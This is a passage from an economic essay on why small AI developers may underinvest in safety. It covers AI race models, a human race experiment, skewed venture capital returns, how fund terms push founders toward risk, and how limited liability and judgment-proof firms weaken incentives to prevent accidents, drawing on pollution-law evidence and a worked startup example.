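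A founder who sees that no rival has launched a similar product could take this as a warning, but may see an opening in the market instead. Camerer and Lovallo suspected that the volunteers in their experiment made a similar mistake about rivals, though the evidence for this is disputed.

Another criticism is of the advice to defer to the group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support this advice. If most people who acted against the majority view did good, a general rule against doing so would prevent a lot of good. This criticism does not change the arithmetic for harmful releases.

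### Unsafe choices by people who know the odds

Companies in a race may neglect safety even when they judge the risk correctly. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed this in a 2016 model, which Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, set out in detail. Each company has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster wipes out the prize for everyone. The model also includes a number e, called enmity, for how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. When all the companies know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses

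safety = Δ / e,

or full safety if Δ is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and knowingly accepts a 60% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that companies can become more dangerous when they learn where they stand in the race. Sharing evidence about a hazard and sharing news of a company's progress may therefore have opposite effects.

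*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) presents a related model in which companies tend to copy the most successful strategy. If cutting corners makes a company 1.5 times as fast and the prize can be reached soon, unsafe development spreads when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%, even though everyone would be better off with safety. The problem shrinks when some companies have many more connections and competitors than others.

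In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested a similar race with people. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In each round, a Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner received 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

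Winning players could lose everything they had earned in the race to a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version. Players had to pass a comprehension test and saw their current risk on screen, so they had little reason to misjudge it.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants analysed | Share of Unsafe choices |
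|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% versions, and found almost no difference between them. They added the 10% version later. It produced about eight percentage points more unsafe play than the other two, a small to moderate effect that barely reached statistical significance. The payoffs help explain why people took so much risk. Two players who chose Safe for nine rounds would tie and earn 59 units each. If one switched to Unsafe for a single round and the other did not respond, the switcher would win outright and could expect about 99 units even in the 90% version.

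Players' taste for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, did not predict unsafe play, but the rival's last move did. When a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607). The link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in the model the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs.

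The evidence on race position is shakier than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (a coefficient of −0.296). This effect was barely significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the model. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate had the opposite sign. The analyses of rivals' moves and race position were also exploratory, as the researchers turned to them after their original predictions failed.

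More than half of the choices were unsafe, even though the players had been told the odds. But the players risked only their own winnings, whereas a founder's decisions about safety also put other people at risk.

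## Why funds that depend on a few large wins favour speed and risk

Venture investors have reason to prefer speed to caution because their returns depend on a few large wins. How much this weakens safety depends on how long a safety measure delays the company and who gains from the delay.

### How unequal the returns are

Many venture investors say that in a typical portfolio, a third of the companies fail, a third return roughly what investors put in, and a third do well. Levine (2014), in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, compared this rule of thumb with data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures on more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013. About 65% of the financings returned less than investors had put in, while 10% returned at least five times the investment and 4% at least ten times. At that rate, if results were independent, 44% of funds with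 20 investments would have no tenfold success. Levine estimated that a fund with average results would earn about 10% a year before fees.

The data count each financing as a separate result, so a company that raised money three times counts three times. Levine's *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven't Changed Much* reports almost identical figures from a later run of the same data. The 2023 update in Correlation Ventures' *VC by the Numbers* shows a smaller share of losses. Nearly half of the financings in companies that exited over the previous decade had lost money, as had 37% of the dollars invested. The exceptionally good years of 2020 and 2021 probably explain part of the improvement. The share of dollars that earned a tenfold return had changed little and was still less than 4%.

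Profits are even more concentrated. Since the early 1990s, according to Correlation Ventures, 5% of the capital invested in American startups has produced 63% of the profits, and 20% has produced about 90%. Dixon (2015), in *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital*, reported a similar pattern in the records of Horsley Bridge, which has invested in hundreds of venture funds since 1985. About 6% of those funds' investments produced about 60% of the returns. Among investments that returned more than ten times their cost, the average return was almost 70 times cost in the best funds and about 20 times in good ones. The best funds also lost money on individual companies more often than good funds did. The best managers may take bigger risks on purpose, but Dixon sorted the funds by their results, so managers who took big risks and got lucky would produce the same pattern.

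Raw figures can make venture capital look better than it is. The economist John Cochrane pointed out that outsiders learn a startup's value mainly when it raises money, finds a buyer or goes public, and all of these are more likely after it has done well. He corrected for this statistically and still found high average returns that varied widely, much like the returns of the smallest companies on Nasdaq. Correlation Ventures' figures include companies that closed, which removes part of the bias, but they leave out companies that carry on without an exit.

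### The power law and its exponent

A power law describes results in which very large values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, fitted one to 1,808 investments made through AngelList, an online platform for investing in startups. Let X be the amount an investment returns for each dollar put in. Above some minimum multiple m, the chance that X is at least x is

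P(X ≥ x) = (x / m)^−(α − 1).

The exponent α sets how quickly large returns become rare. Othman estimated it at about 2.3, which makes a return ten times as large about 20 times as rare (10^1.3 ≈ 20). In his data, 1% of the profitable investments returned at least 22 times their cost. The formula predicts that about 0.05% would return at least 220 times their cost.

When α is above 2, the average result is m × (α − 1) / (α − 2). The table shows how sensitive that average is to the exponent.

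| Exponent α | How much rarer a tenfold larger return is | Average return | Share of proceeds from the best 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 100 times | 2 × m | 22% |
| 2.3 | 20 times | 4.3 × m | 50% |
| 2.1 | 13 times | 11 × m | 76% |

If α were 2 or less, the average return would be infinite. Othman notes that every early investment would then be worth making at any price, which nobody believes. He also tried a log-normal curve, which would fit if companies' values changed by many small random percentages. It matched the data for returns up to about ten times the investment, but it implied that the best actual return, more than 100 times the investment, was almost impossible.

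The estimate is limited because many of the returns were paper values based on a company's latest funding round, and the formula describes only profitable investments. But it helps explain why so many funds disappoint. Othman drew portfolios of ten investments at random, and 74% of them did worse after fees than an equal stake in all 1,808 investments, because most small portfolios missed the largest winners.

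Returns are similarly unequal between funds. Among funds started in 2017, the median was worth 1.89 times what its investors had paid in, and a fund at the 90th percentile 4.08 times, according to Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance*. Walker (2026) adds in *Most Venture Funds Will Underperform Public Markets* that even funds in the top quarter often earn too little to justify locking money up for years. A manager who wants to raise another fund therefore has good reason to aim for an exceptional result.

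Scott Shane, a professor of entrepreneurship who also manages a venture fund, thinks investors overrate the importance of finding big winners. In CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026), he considers 100 investments of $1 million each. Sixty return nothing, 25 return 1.8 times the investment, ten return five times, four return 18 times and one returns 50 times. He concludes that reducing failures by a tenth raises returns much more than making the 50-fold return a tenth more likely.

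Shane's outcomes add up to $217 million, not the $260 million he gives, and his conclusion depends on what counts as a winner. If six of the 60 failures had returned 1.8 times the investment, the portfolio would gain $10.8 million. Making the 50-fold result 10% more frequent would add only $5 million, but doing the same for the 18-fold results as well would bring the gain to $12.2 million, so avoiding failures and finding winners would matter about equally. His argument would give investors a reason to pay for safety if accidents caused many of the failures. In the worked example, however, 96% of such companies fail, and the programme lowers the chance of a serious incident by only 1.5 percentage points.

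### What one failure costs a fund

Suppose a $200 million fund puts $10 million into each of 20 companies. Nineteen return nothing and one returns 60 times the investment, or $600 million. The profit is $400 million, and the managers' customary 20% share is $80 million. They would have earned $2 million more if one of the failures had returned its $10 million, and $12 million less if the winner had returned a tenth less.

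The managers' share of profits is also a convex payoff, meaning that it rises more after a very good result than it falls after a very bad one. If the fund were certain to return exactly $200 million, the managers would earn no profit share. If it had an even chance of returning $400 million or nothing, its average return would still be $200 million, but the managers could expect 50% × 20% × $200 million = $20 million. That money would come from the fund's investors, who bear all the losses and keep only part of the gains. Most of them have only a small part of their money in venture capital, so they can tolerate the risk, though they would not choose it without a higher average return.

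Some evidence suggests that venture funds earn higher returns when they take more risk on individual companies. Broughman and Wansley cite research by Ewens and colleagues, who compared funds by how much of their risk came from individual companies rather than the whole market. The riskiest 25% of funds beat the return expected for their market risk by 2.55% per quarter, while the least risky 25% fell short by 1.6%. However, a single huge success makes a fund look both riskier and more profitable, so deliberate risk-taking may not be the cause of the higher returns.

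Diversification has limits too. In simulations by Correlation Ventures, portfolios of eight companies lost money 28% of the time and portfolios of 100 did so 6% of the time. The simulations picked investments at random, but real deals that share a market or region tend to succeed together. *Beyond Picking Winners* (Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) found that this correlation leaves a portfolio's average result unchanged but makes extreme successes more likely, especially in concentrated portfolios. A fund that invests mostly in AI can absorb one company's accident much more easily than a scandal that turns customers or regulators against the whole industry. Its managers therefore have some interest in preventing accidents that could cause such a scandal, but one company's safety programme also protects its competitors, so each fund would prefer that others paid.

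### Investors as monitors

In the older academic account, which Broughman and Wansley call the monitor model, investors are the careful party. William Sahlman set out its main ideas in 1990, and Ronald Gilson introduced them to legal scholars in 2003. Investors know less than founders about the product, so they may back the wrong company. After they invest, founders may waste the money or work less hard.

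The usual terms of a venture deal reduce both dangers. Founders' shares, funding in rounds and board seats give founders reasons to work hard and let investors intervene, or even replace them, if they don't. Preferred stock makes founders bear more of the loss from a poor result, which should discourage those who doubt their own business. Sahlman and Gilson both saw that such pay could tempt founders to gamble, but expected investors' active oversight to prevent it.

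Broughman and Wansley accept much of this account but think it gets attitudes to risk backwards. In their view, funds are more willing to take risks than founders, because a fund spreads its risk across many companies while a founder has only one. Founders also keep control of their companies longer than they used to, which is hard to explain if oversight is investors' main contribution. Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda, two scholars of venture capital, questioned the common explanation that funds compete for founders by promising to leave them alone. They asked why funds do not keep their oversight and compete by paying more for the shares.

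Broughman and Wansley answer that a higher price is a poor way to attract a cautious founder. The founder keeps a larger stake in one risky company but values the extra stake at less than it costs the fund. Immediate cash or a promise of security can be worth more to the founder and cost the fund less.

### The risk-seeking model step by step

In Broughman and Wansley's main example, a founder with no savings needs $20 million in two rounds of $10 million. Events happen in this order:

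1. A fund invests the first $10 million.
2. The founder chooses a cautious or a risky strategy. The contract cannot specify which, because the choice is too complicated to describe in advance.
3. Everyone learns whether the company has started well.
4. The fund invests the other $10 million. It may also replace the founder or buy some of the founder's shares.
5. A buyer pays for the company, and the shareholders divide the money.

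A good start and a good finish each have a 50% chance, so all four combinations are equally likely.

| Start and finish | Value under the cautious strategy | Value under the risky strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Bad start, bad finish | $12 million | $0 |
| Bad start, good finish | $25 million | $50 million |
| Good start, bad finish | $20 million | $0 |
| Good start, good finish | $75 million | $150 million |
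| Average | $33 million | $50 million |

A diversified investor prefers the risky strategy because it has the higher average payoff. The founder's satisfaction grows only with the square root of wealth, so four times the money brings twice the satisfaction. If the fund buys common stock, the founder's payoff averages $23 million under the cautious strategy and $40 million under the risky one, before subtracting the share sold in the first round. But the founder values the cautious strategy the same as a certain $18.9 million and the risky one the same as a certain $17.8 million, and so chooses caution.

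Participating preferred stock switches the founder's choice from the cautious strategy to the risky one. Investors take back their $20 million before the founder receives anything, so a sale for $12 million or $20 million is worth no more to the founder than a complete failure. The cautious strategy is then worth as much to the founder as a guaranteed $5.8 million, and the risky one as much as a guaranteed $14.9 million.

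This solves the fund's problem but leaves the founder with more risk. The fund can reduce that risk by buying a few of the founder's shares early, in a secondary sale. Suppose it pays the founder $2 million for shares after a good start, at a fair price. The fund loses nothing on average, and the founder's average payout stays at $30 million. But the whole arrangement becomes worth about $2.5 million more to the founder, because some of the uncertain payout is now cash.

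A fund that monitored closely could raise the company's value by 10% after a bad start, if necessary by replacing the founder. A replaced founder would lose the satisfaction of running the company, valued at $2 million in the example. Overall, the founder values the monitoring fund's offer at $14.70 million, the lenient fund's offer at $14.74 million, and the lenient fund's offer with early cash at $17.20 million. Broughman and Wansley chose the numbers to make the first two values close, so the example shows that a founder can sensibly prefer a lenient fund, but not how many do.

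In what Broughman and Wansley call an implicit bargain, the fund offers founders early cash, job security and a soft landing after a failure. A partner at a Silicon Valley law firm said in 2021 that half of Series A and Series B deals included some early cash for founders. A soft landing may be a job at another company, money for the founder's next startup, or a sale to a buyer that mainly wants the staff. These promises are hard to put in a contract, so founders rely on the fund's reputation. Funds seem to protect that reputation. They rarely sue founders, and research that Broughman and Wansley cite found that funds that did sue went on to make fewer investments.

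### The strategies this bargain encourages

Broughman and Wansley describe four strategies that raise the chance of an enormous success along with the chance of failure:

- **Blitzscaling** means growing as fast as possible and accepting waste and mistakes.
- **Underwater expansion** means growing while the company loses money on each sale.
- **Regulatory entrepreneurship** means selling a product that is illegal or arguably illegal, in the hope that its popularity will change the law.
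- **Venture predation** means using investors' money to undercut rivals until they leave the market.

Blitzscaling, which puts a company's speed first, is the venture strategy most closely linked to weak safety spending. Reid Hoffman, the venture investor who coined the term, advises founders to release products that embarrass them and to ignore problems that do not threaten the company soon. He writes that a founder who puts speed first "might invest less in security" and wait for failures before building tools to check quality. At the payments company PayPal, he and his colleagues put off dealing with illegal transactions because they thought the company was still too small for the problem to matter. Hoffman does limit his advice, accepting that synthetic biology needs tighter control of risk.

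Regulatory entrepreneurship could also affect safety, since some of the rules a startup ignores may protect the public. This strategy made Uber and Airbnb very valuable, but Aereo, which let customers watch broadcast television online, went bankrupt within months of losing a copyright case in the Supreme Court. A fund's gains from one company like Uber can cover its losses on many like Aereo.

This evidence shows what some investors recommend in public and what some of their companies did. Broughman and Wansley acknowledge that they cannot observe the advice investors give in private or the strategies founders rejected. None of their cases involves an AI developer that cut its safety budget because a fund asked it to.

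### How the liquidation preference affects risk-taking

Investors in the worked example hold convertible preferred stock rather than the participating preferred stock in Broughman and Wansley's model. The table shows how these investors and the common shareholders would divide the proceeds at different sale prices.

| Sale price | Investors receive | Founders and employees receive |
|---|---|---|
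| $20 million | $20 million | $0 |
| $30 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| $100 million | $20 million | $80 million |
| $200 million | $40 million | $160 million |

Suppose the company can accept a guaranteed $20 million sale, or gamble on a 10% chance of selling for $200 million and a 90% chance of getting nothing. Both options are worth $20 million on average. The founders and employees would get nothing from the guaranteed sale and an average of $16 million from the gamble. Investors would get $20 million from the guaranteed sale but an average of only $4 million from the gamble, so here the investors would favour caution.

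Founders' and investors' interests reverse at a sale price of around $100 million, where investors start to convert. Replacing a certain $100 million sale with an even chance of $60 million or $140 million lowers the average for founders and employees from $80 million to $76 million and raises the investors' average from $20 million to $24 million. Convertible preferred stock therefore encourages founders to gamble when the company is worth little, and can discourage them when it is doing moderately well. Broughman and Wansley recognise this, but expect the encouragement to matter more, since most startups never reach a profitable sale. They cite Hall and Woodward's finding that about three quarters of founders receive nothing at exit.

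An American court case over the sale of Trados, a translation software company, shows how investors can behave. Trados had just earned a record quarterly profit of $1.1 million when its investors pressed for a sale because they saw no chance of a very large success. The company sold for $60 million. Managers received $7.8 million under a special bonus plan, preferred shareholders took the other $52.2 million, and common shareholders got nothing. The court found that the investors on the board had a conflict of interest, but that the price was fair.

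Good Technology, which made security software for phones, took the opposite course. In March 2015 its board turned down an offer of $825 million, hoping that a stock market listing would value the company at more than $1 billion. Six months later it sold for $425 million, of which common shareholders received $40 million. They sued, and settled for $52 million before trial. In both companies, the investors had little interest in a merely decent result. Such investors may have just as little interest in a safety programme that makes a company steadier but less likely to become huge.

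### What delay costs in the worked example

The safety programme in the worked example costs $2 million. Suppose that it also delays the product, and that this lowers the chance of the $2 billion success from 4% to 3.5%. The delay costs the owners

(4% − 3.5%) × $2 billion = $10 million.

The programme would cost the owners $12 million in total, but it would prevent only $6 million of harm to outsiders and protect about $1.5 million of the company's value. Even owners who expected to pay for all the damage would therefore turn it down. They would accept it only if the delay reduced the chance of success by less than about 0.3 percentage points.

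The half-point drop is invented, like the other figures, but each point is worth more when the prize is larger. George and Clark (2026), in *Why $1B Exits are Dead*, discuss why AI companies may become much larger than most investors expect. If the prize were $4 billion, the same delay would cost $20 million, while the harm avoided would stay at $6 million. Correlation Ventures wrote in March 2026 that it was too early to see AI's effect on venture returns, so it is unknown whether such prizes will be common.

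Investors own a fifth of the company and bear $2 million of the $10 million loss from the delay, while the founders and employees bear $8 million. The founders may still have less reason to hurry. Suppose one founder holds the whole 80%, has no other wealth and values money by the square-root rule. A 4% chance of $1.6 billion is worth the same to this founder as a certain $2.56 million, and a 3.5% chance is worth $1.96 million. The delay therefore costs the founder the equivalent of $600,000, less than a third of what it costs the diversified investors.

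Early cash narrows the gap. If the founder already had $2 million, the same delay would cost the equivalent of $1.1 million. A payment that makes a founder more comfortable with risk can therefore also make caution seem more expensive.

### How much of the loss falls on society

The owners' $10 million loss is not necessarily a loss to everyone. If a rival wins the customers with an equally good product, most of the money simply goes to the rival's owners. If nobody else would have built the product, the public loses it too. Let s be the share of the $10 million that society loses. The programme is still worth its cost when

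$6 million > $2 million + s × $10 million,

which means that s must be below 40%.

| Share of the $10 million that passes to a rival | Loss to society from the delay | Net value of the programme to society |
|---|---|---|
| All | $0 | +$4 million |
| 80% | $2 million | +$2 million |
| 50% | $5 million | −$1 million |
| None | $10 million | −$6 million |

A startup that declines the programme underinvests in safety if at least 60% of the loss becomes a rival's gain. Below that share, declining may be the right decision for society as well as for the owners. A small developer that builds on the same general model as its competitors probably loses most of its lead to them, but one with an unusual medical product may have no close rival.

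The loss to society could also exceed $10 million, because customers usually value a product at more than they pay for it. And if the rival that gains the business skips safety tests, some of the $6 million of harm avoided may still occur. A requirement that applied to all competitors would prevent this. No company would fall behind the others, and the remaining loss would be that customers got the product later. We can't determine which case is typical from venture return data, because they record what investors earned and not what customers gained or what business rivals took over.

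### Reasons to doubt that investors weaken safety

Venture funds have financed useful inventions by taking risks. Amazon, Apple and Google all began with venture money, and a fund that insisted on steady results would have little reason to back companies that will probably fail. When a failed bet hurts only willing investors, society may want more such bets. Broughman and Wansley do not call for an end to risk-seeking, and they doubt that any simple policy could curb its excesses while keeping its strengths.

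But commercial risk is different from risk to outsiders. A company can gamble on an unproven technology and still test it carefully. Selling below cost mostly endangers investors' money and competitors' businesses, so evidence that funds encourage large losses does not establish that they encourage accidents. Investors' incentives weaken safety mainly when safety work takes time or money that the company needs in order to win. We should therefore expect a fund to resist a three-month wait before release more strongly than monitoring after launch.

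An accident can also destroy the company a fund is counting on. In the $200 million fund described earlier, the single winner supplies all the proceeds, so the fund's managers would have strong reason to protect it once they knew which company it was. In the worked example, the programme removes a 1.5% chance of losing the company. If it caused no delay, it would pay for itself once the company was worth more than about $133 million, even if the owners ignored all harm to outsiders.

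Delay changes this calculation whatever the company is worth. If it lowers the chance of success from 4% to 3.5%, it removes an eighth of that chance, whereas the programme protects only 1.5% of the company's value. Fear of a scandal is therefore most likely to persuade investors once the company has a secure lead and a short delay would do it little harm. Before that, they may prefer to accept the risk. Funds also have less reason to fear harms that they expect to appear only after they have sold their shares.

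## Harm larger than the company can pay for

Limited liability means that owners lose nothing more when harm exceeds what their company can pay. This alone can make a safety measure look too expensive to them, even if they judge the risk correctly.

### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) formally analyzes this incentive. Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000, and so has no more reason to prevent that accident than to prevent one that causes $30,000 of damage.

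Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, H the harm, and A the assets of whoever causes it. The best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x) × H.

A company that must pay for any harm it causes, and thinks only of money, minimises

x + p(x) × min(A, H),

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two. If H is larger than A, the company takes too little care. In Shavell's model, care rises with assets, and a company with very few assets takes no care at all. It may also enter a business it should have stayed out of. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

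In the worked example, an incident does $400 million of harm, but the owners can lose only the company, which is worth $100 million. Even with correct beliefs and no delay, the safety programme is worth only

1.5% × $100 million = $1.5 million

to them. They decline to pay $2 million for it, although it would prevent $6 million of harm to other people.

This cause can combine with a founder's optimism to reduce safety spending. A founder who puts the risk of an incident at 0.4% instead of the true 2% would expect the programme to save the owners only $300,000. That figure would rise to $1.5 million if the founder learned the true risk, or to $1.2 million if the owners had to pay for all the harm but the founder still believed the 0.4% estimate. The founder would buy the programme only if both things changed.

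The owners also have no reason to make an accident smaller if the smaller accident would still ruin them. Suppose the startup could release its agent to fewer retailers at first, which would cut the harm from an incident to $150 million. At a 2% risk, this would reduce outsiders' expected losses by $5 million. The owners would gain nothing, because they would lose $100 million either way.

Victims would recover much less than the owners lose. Of the company's $100 million value, $80 million depends on hopes of future success, which the incident would destroy. At most $20 million in cash would remain, or five cents for each dollar of harm. The investors' liquidation preference would not reduce this sum, because it puts them ahead of common shareholders but not ahead of people the company owes. Lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid before accident victims, as Hansmann and Kraakman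 explain in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*.

They add that owners can close a company and share out its assets before anyone sues. American states commonly let victims pursue those payouts for only three to five years, and a startup may have nothing left to share out when it closes. In the worked example, if an incident came to light only after the company had succeeded or failed, victims would have a solvent company to sue in 4% of cases. The programme would then be worth 1.5% × 4% × $400 million = $240,000 to the owners.

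### How the liability rule changes the result

The discussion so far has assumed strict liability, under which a company must pay for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence, because taking reasonable care frees the company from liability instead of only making liability less likely.

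The table shows how both rules apply to startups of different values, assuming that a court would accept the programme as reasonable care and that a company cleared of negligence would survive the incident.

| Value of the company | Value of the programme to its owners under strict liability | Under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $0.3 million | $0.4 million |
| $100 million | $1.5 million | $2 million |
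| $150 million | $2.25 million | $3 million |
| $400 million | $6 million | $8 million |

Under negligence, the owners would buy the $2 million programme once the company was worth $100 million, instead of the $133 million needed under strict liability. The startup in the worked example is worth exactly $100 million. But if its customers would leave after an incident whatever a court decided, the company would fail even under the negligence rule, and the programme would be worth only $1.5 million to the owners, as it is under strict liability.

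Judgment-proof companies also have little reason to insure themselves. A fair premium for $400 million of cover against a 2% risk would be $8 million. Even if the insurance kept the company in business, $6 million of that premium would pay for losses the owners would never have borne. Shavell considers compulsory insurance, which improves care only if insurers can tell how careful a company is.

### Evidence from polluting industries

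*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) uses a change in American pollution law to test whether companies take less care when their owners have less to lose. Federal law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, and the worst sites cost an average of $43 million each. A subsidiary (a company owned by another company) may be unable to pay. Before 1998, courts in some regions could make the parent company pay if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to do so. That year, the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* limited this liability to parents that directly operated the polluting plant.

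The ruling gave parents new protection in those regions but changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups, using data on 6,953 parent companies and allowing for differences between parents and between chemicals. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their ground pollution by 5–9% relative to the others. They also cut back by 15–17% on equipment and process changes that reduce pollution. Output and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution did not come from extra production.

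Two further results suggest that liability was the reason. The increase was concentrated in financially weaker subsidiaries, which were the least likely to be able to pay for a clean-up, and independent plants in the same regions showed no increase. The effect was also stronger where executives' pay gave them more to gain from risk, so limited liability and convex payoffs may reinforce each other. But a venture fund with a fifth of a startup's shares usually has less power than a parent company, which can approve or refuse its subsidiary's spending on equipment.

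Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, studied injuries from chemical spills in American states between 1987 and 1995. The number of states with strict liability for polluters rose from 27 to 40 in that time, while the rest relied on negligence. In strict-liability states, a 1% increase in the number of small manufacturing plants was associated with 1.24% more injuries, and the number of larger plants made no difference. In negligence states, 1% more large plants was associated with 1.73% more injuries, and small plants had no clear effect. This pattern fits Shavell's model if small firms can ignore strict liability because they could not pay the damages anyway.

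Alberini and Austin's result is less secure than Akey and Appel's. They had no data on firms' assets or insurance, so they used the number of employees as a substitute for wealth. Their estimates depended heavily on the method. In a simple comparison, strict liability was associated with more than twice as many injuries. After they accounted for states with bad spill records being more likely to adopt strict liability, it was associated with fewer injuries. They also cite theoretical work showing that when the size of the damage is uncertain, richer firms are not always more careful.

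Large companies may respond to liability by handing dangerous work to small ones. In 1973 Allied Chemical contracted out production of the pesticide Kepone to a small firm run by two of its former employees. The plant contaminated its surroundings, and regulators fined the firm $3.8 million. According to Alberini and Austin, the firm was worth $32 at the time and never paid the fine.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied the entry of small firms into American industries between 1967 and 1980. Hansmann and Kraakman report that the number of small firms grew faster in the more hazardous industries, relative to the general trend, but that the study did not separate independent firms from subsidiaries. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, also found more production by small firms in industries where employers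 could be sued over workers' exposure to hazardous materials.

Later evidence on spills gives less support to this idea. Another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* concludes that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow in response to state liability laws. The two lines of research covered different harms and laws, so the later result does not refute the earlier one. The evidence that protected owners spend less on prevention is stronger than the evidence that hazards move to small firms.

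### Which AI harms could exceed a startup's assets

None of these studies covered software companies, so applying them to AI is an inference. Its strength depends on how many people one fault can reach and how much each person loses. A startup with $20 million in cash and 50,000 users could not cover a fault that cost each user more than $400. If it had only $5 million, the size of the median AI deal in 2025, the limit would be $100 per user.

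Many faults cause harm well below what the company can pay for. If an agent sends one customer the wrong invoice, or a writing tool loses a day's work, even a small company can usually pay the resulting claims. Limited liability does not explain weak spending on preventing these faults.

Other harms could easily exceed a startup's assets. A leak might expose every customer's records at once, and a medical product might give the same dangerous advice to thousands of patients. An agent could damage computer systems belonging to people who never dealt with the company. Harm is hardest to limit when a company publishes a model with a dangerous ability, because the company cannot recall the copies.

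AI legal services show how a very small company could cause more harm than it can pay for. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) observes that early-stage companies with limited funds often provide these services, and can offer them to thousands of users at low cost. A human lawyer's mistake usually hurts one client at a time, but a systematic error in a model could hurt many users before anyone noticed, and the total damages could be many times the company's assets. Amir and colleagues base this on how the services work, not on a count of claims.

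A legal AI startup may escape paying even for harm it could afford. Many providers' terms of service exclude liability and describe the product as legal information instead of advice. An injured user would also have to prove what went wrong inside the model, and people often use these services because they can't afford a lawyer. With AI agents, victims may not know whom to sue. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes how several companies' agents can work together on a task, leaving it unclear which one caused the damage.

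If victims identify the company and win their case with probability r, its expected payment falls from p × min(A, H) to p × r × min(A, H). A low r weakens deterrence for rich companies too, so giving a startup more assets would not solve this part of the problem.

### The case for limited liability

Limited liability makes it easier to raise money for risky companies, because shareholders can spread their savings over many businesses without watching each one closely or worrying about how rich the other shareholders are. According to the economic literature that Akey and Appel review, the rule has helped capital markets grow, although many of these benefits do not apply when one company owns another.

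The law professors Hansmann and Kraakman accept that limited liability makes sense for lenders and suppliers, who can set their terms in advance. Because accident victims cannot, Hansmann and Kraakman propose that shareholders should owe accident damages in proportion to their holdings. In the worked example, the company's $20 million in cash would leave $380 million unpaid, and the investors would owe a fifth of that, or $76 million. Including the $20 million value of their shares, they would stand to lose $96 million. The programme would then be worth 1.5% × $96 million = $1.44 million to them, more than their $400,000 share of its cost, so they would want the company to run it.

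The founders and employees would owe the other $304 million, and few of them could pay it. Hansmann and Kraakman recognise that personal bankruptcy would still limit what such shareholders lose. Investors might also refuse to fund a company that could cost them almost four times what they invested, even if the company was worth starting.

The startup in the worked example is worth starting if its value to its owners roughly matches its value to society. Without the programme, it causes an average of $8 million of harm, far less than the $80 million its chance of success is worth. A rule requiring companies to have at least $400 million in assets would exclude it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can exclude companies that ought to operate. Amir and colleagues similarly warn that heavier liability could discourage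 useful experiments with a new technology.

### What else founders have to lose

Founders can have more at stake than their shares. Shavell points out that the threat of prison can deter someone with no assets, and that courts sometimes set limited liability aside and make shareholders pay. An accident can also damage a founder's reputation with future investors, employees and customers.

Suppose one founder holds 80% of the startup in the worked example. The founder's share of the programme's cost is $1.6 million, and the programme protects 1.5% × $80 million = $1.2 million of the founder's stake. To break even, the founder would have to consider disgrace or prosecution after an incident as bad as losing about another $27 million. Some founders might, and others would buy the programme because they did not want to hurt anyone. Investors who promise to help founders after a failure reduce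 the personal harm, at least if they keep that promise after a scandal.

Concern for reputation does most to make companies careful when the people who could be hurt are also their customers. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that market pressure adds to the effect of liability when accidents involve a product's buyers, but does much less when catastrophes hit outsiders. For example, a retailer choosing an AI agent can ask about past failures and go elsewhere, but the shoppers whose records the agent handles usually do not know which company built it.

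## What small AI developers do about safety

Researchers have not measured how much small AI developers spend on safety. They have recorded whether startups have principles in writing, what engineers say they do, and what companies publish about their products. Much of this evidence concerns bias and privacy rather than accidents, and only some of it separates small companies from large ones.

### What startups reported in 2021

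The most direct evidence comes from a survey in *Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022). The researchers contacted 3,790 AI startups between January and March 2021 and received 225 replies (6%). The startups were about four years old and had 36 employees on average. The survey predates ChatGPT, and the industry has changed since.

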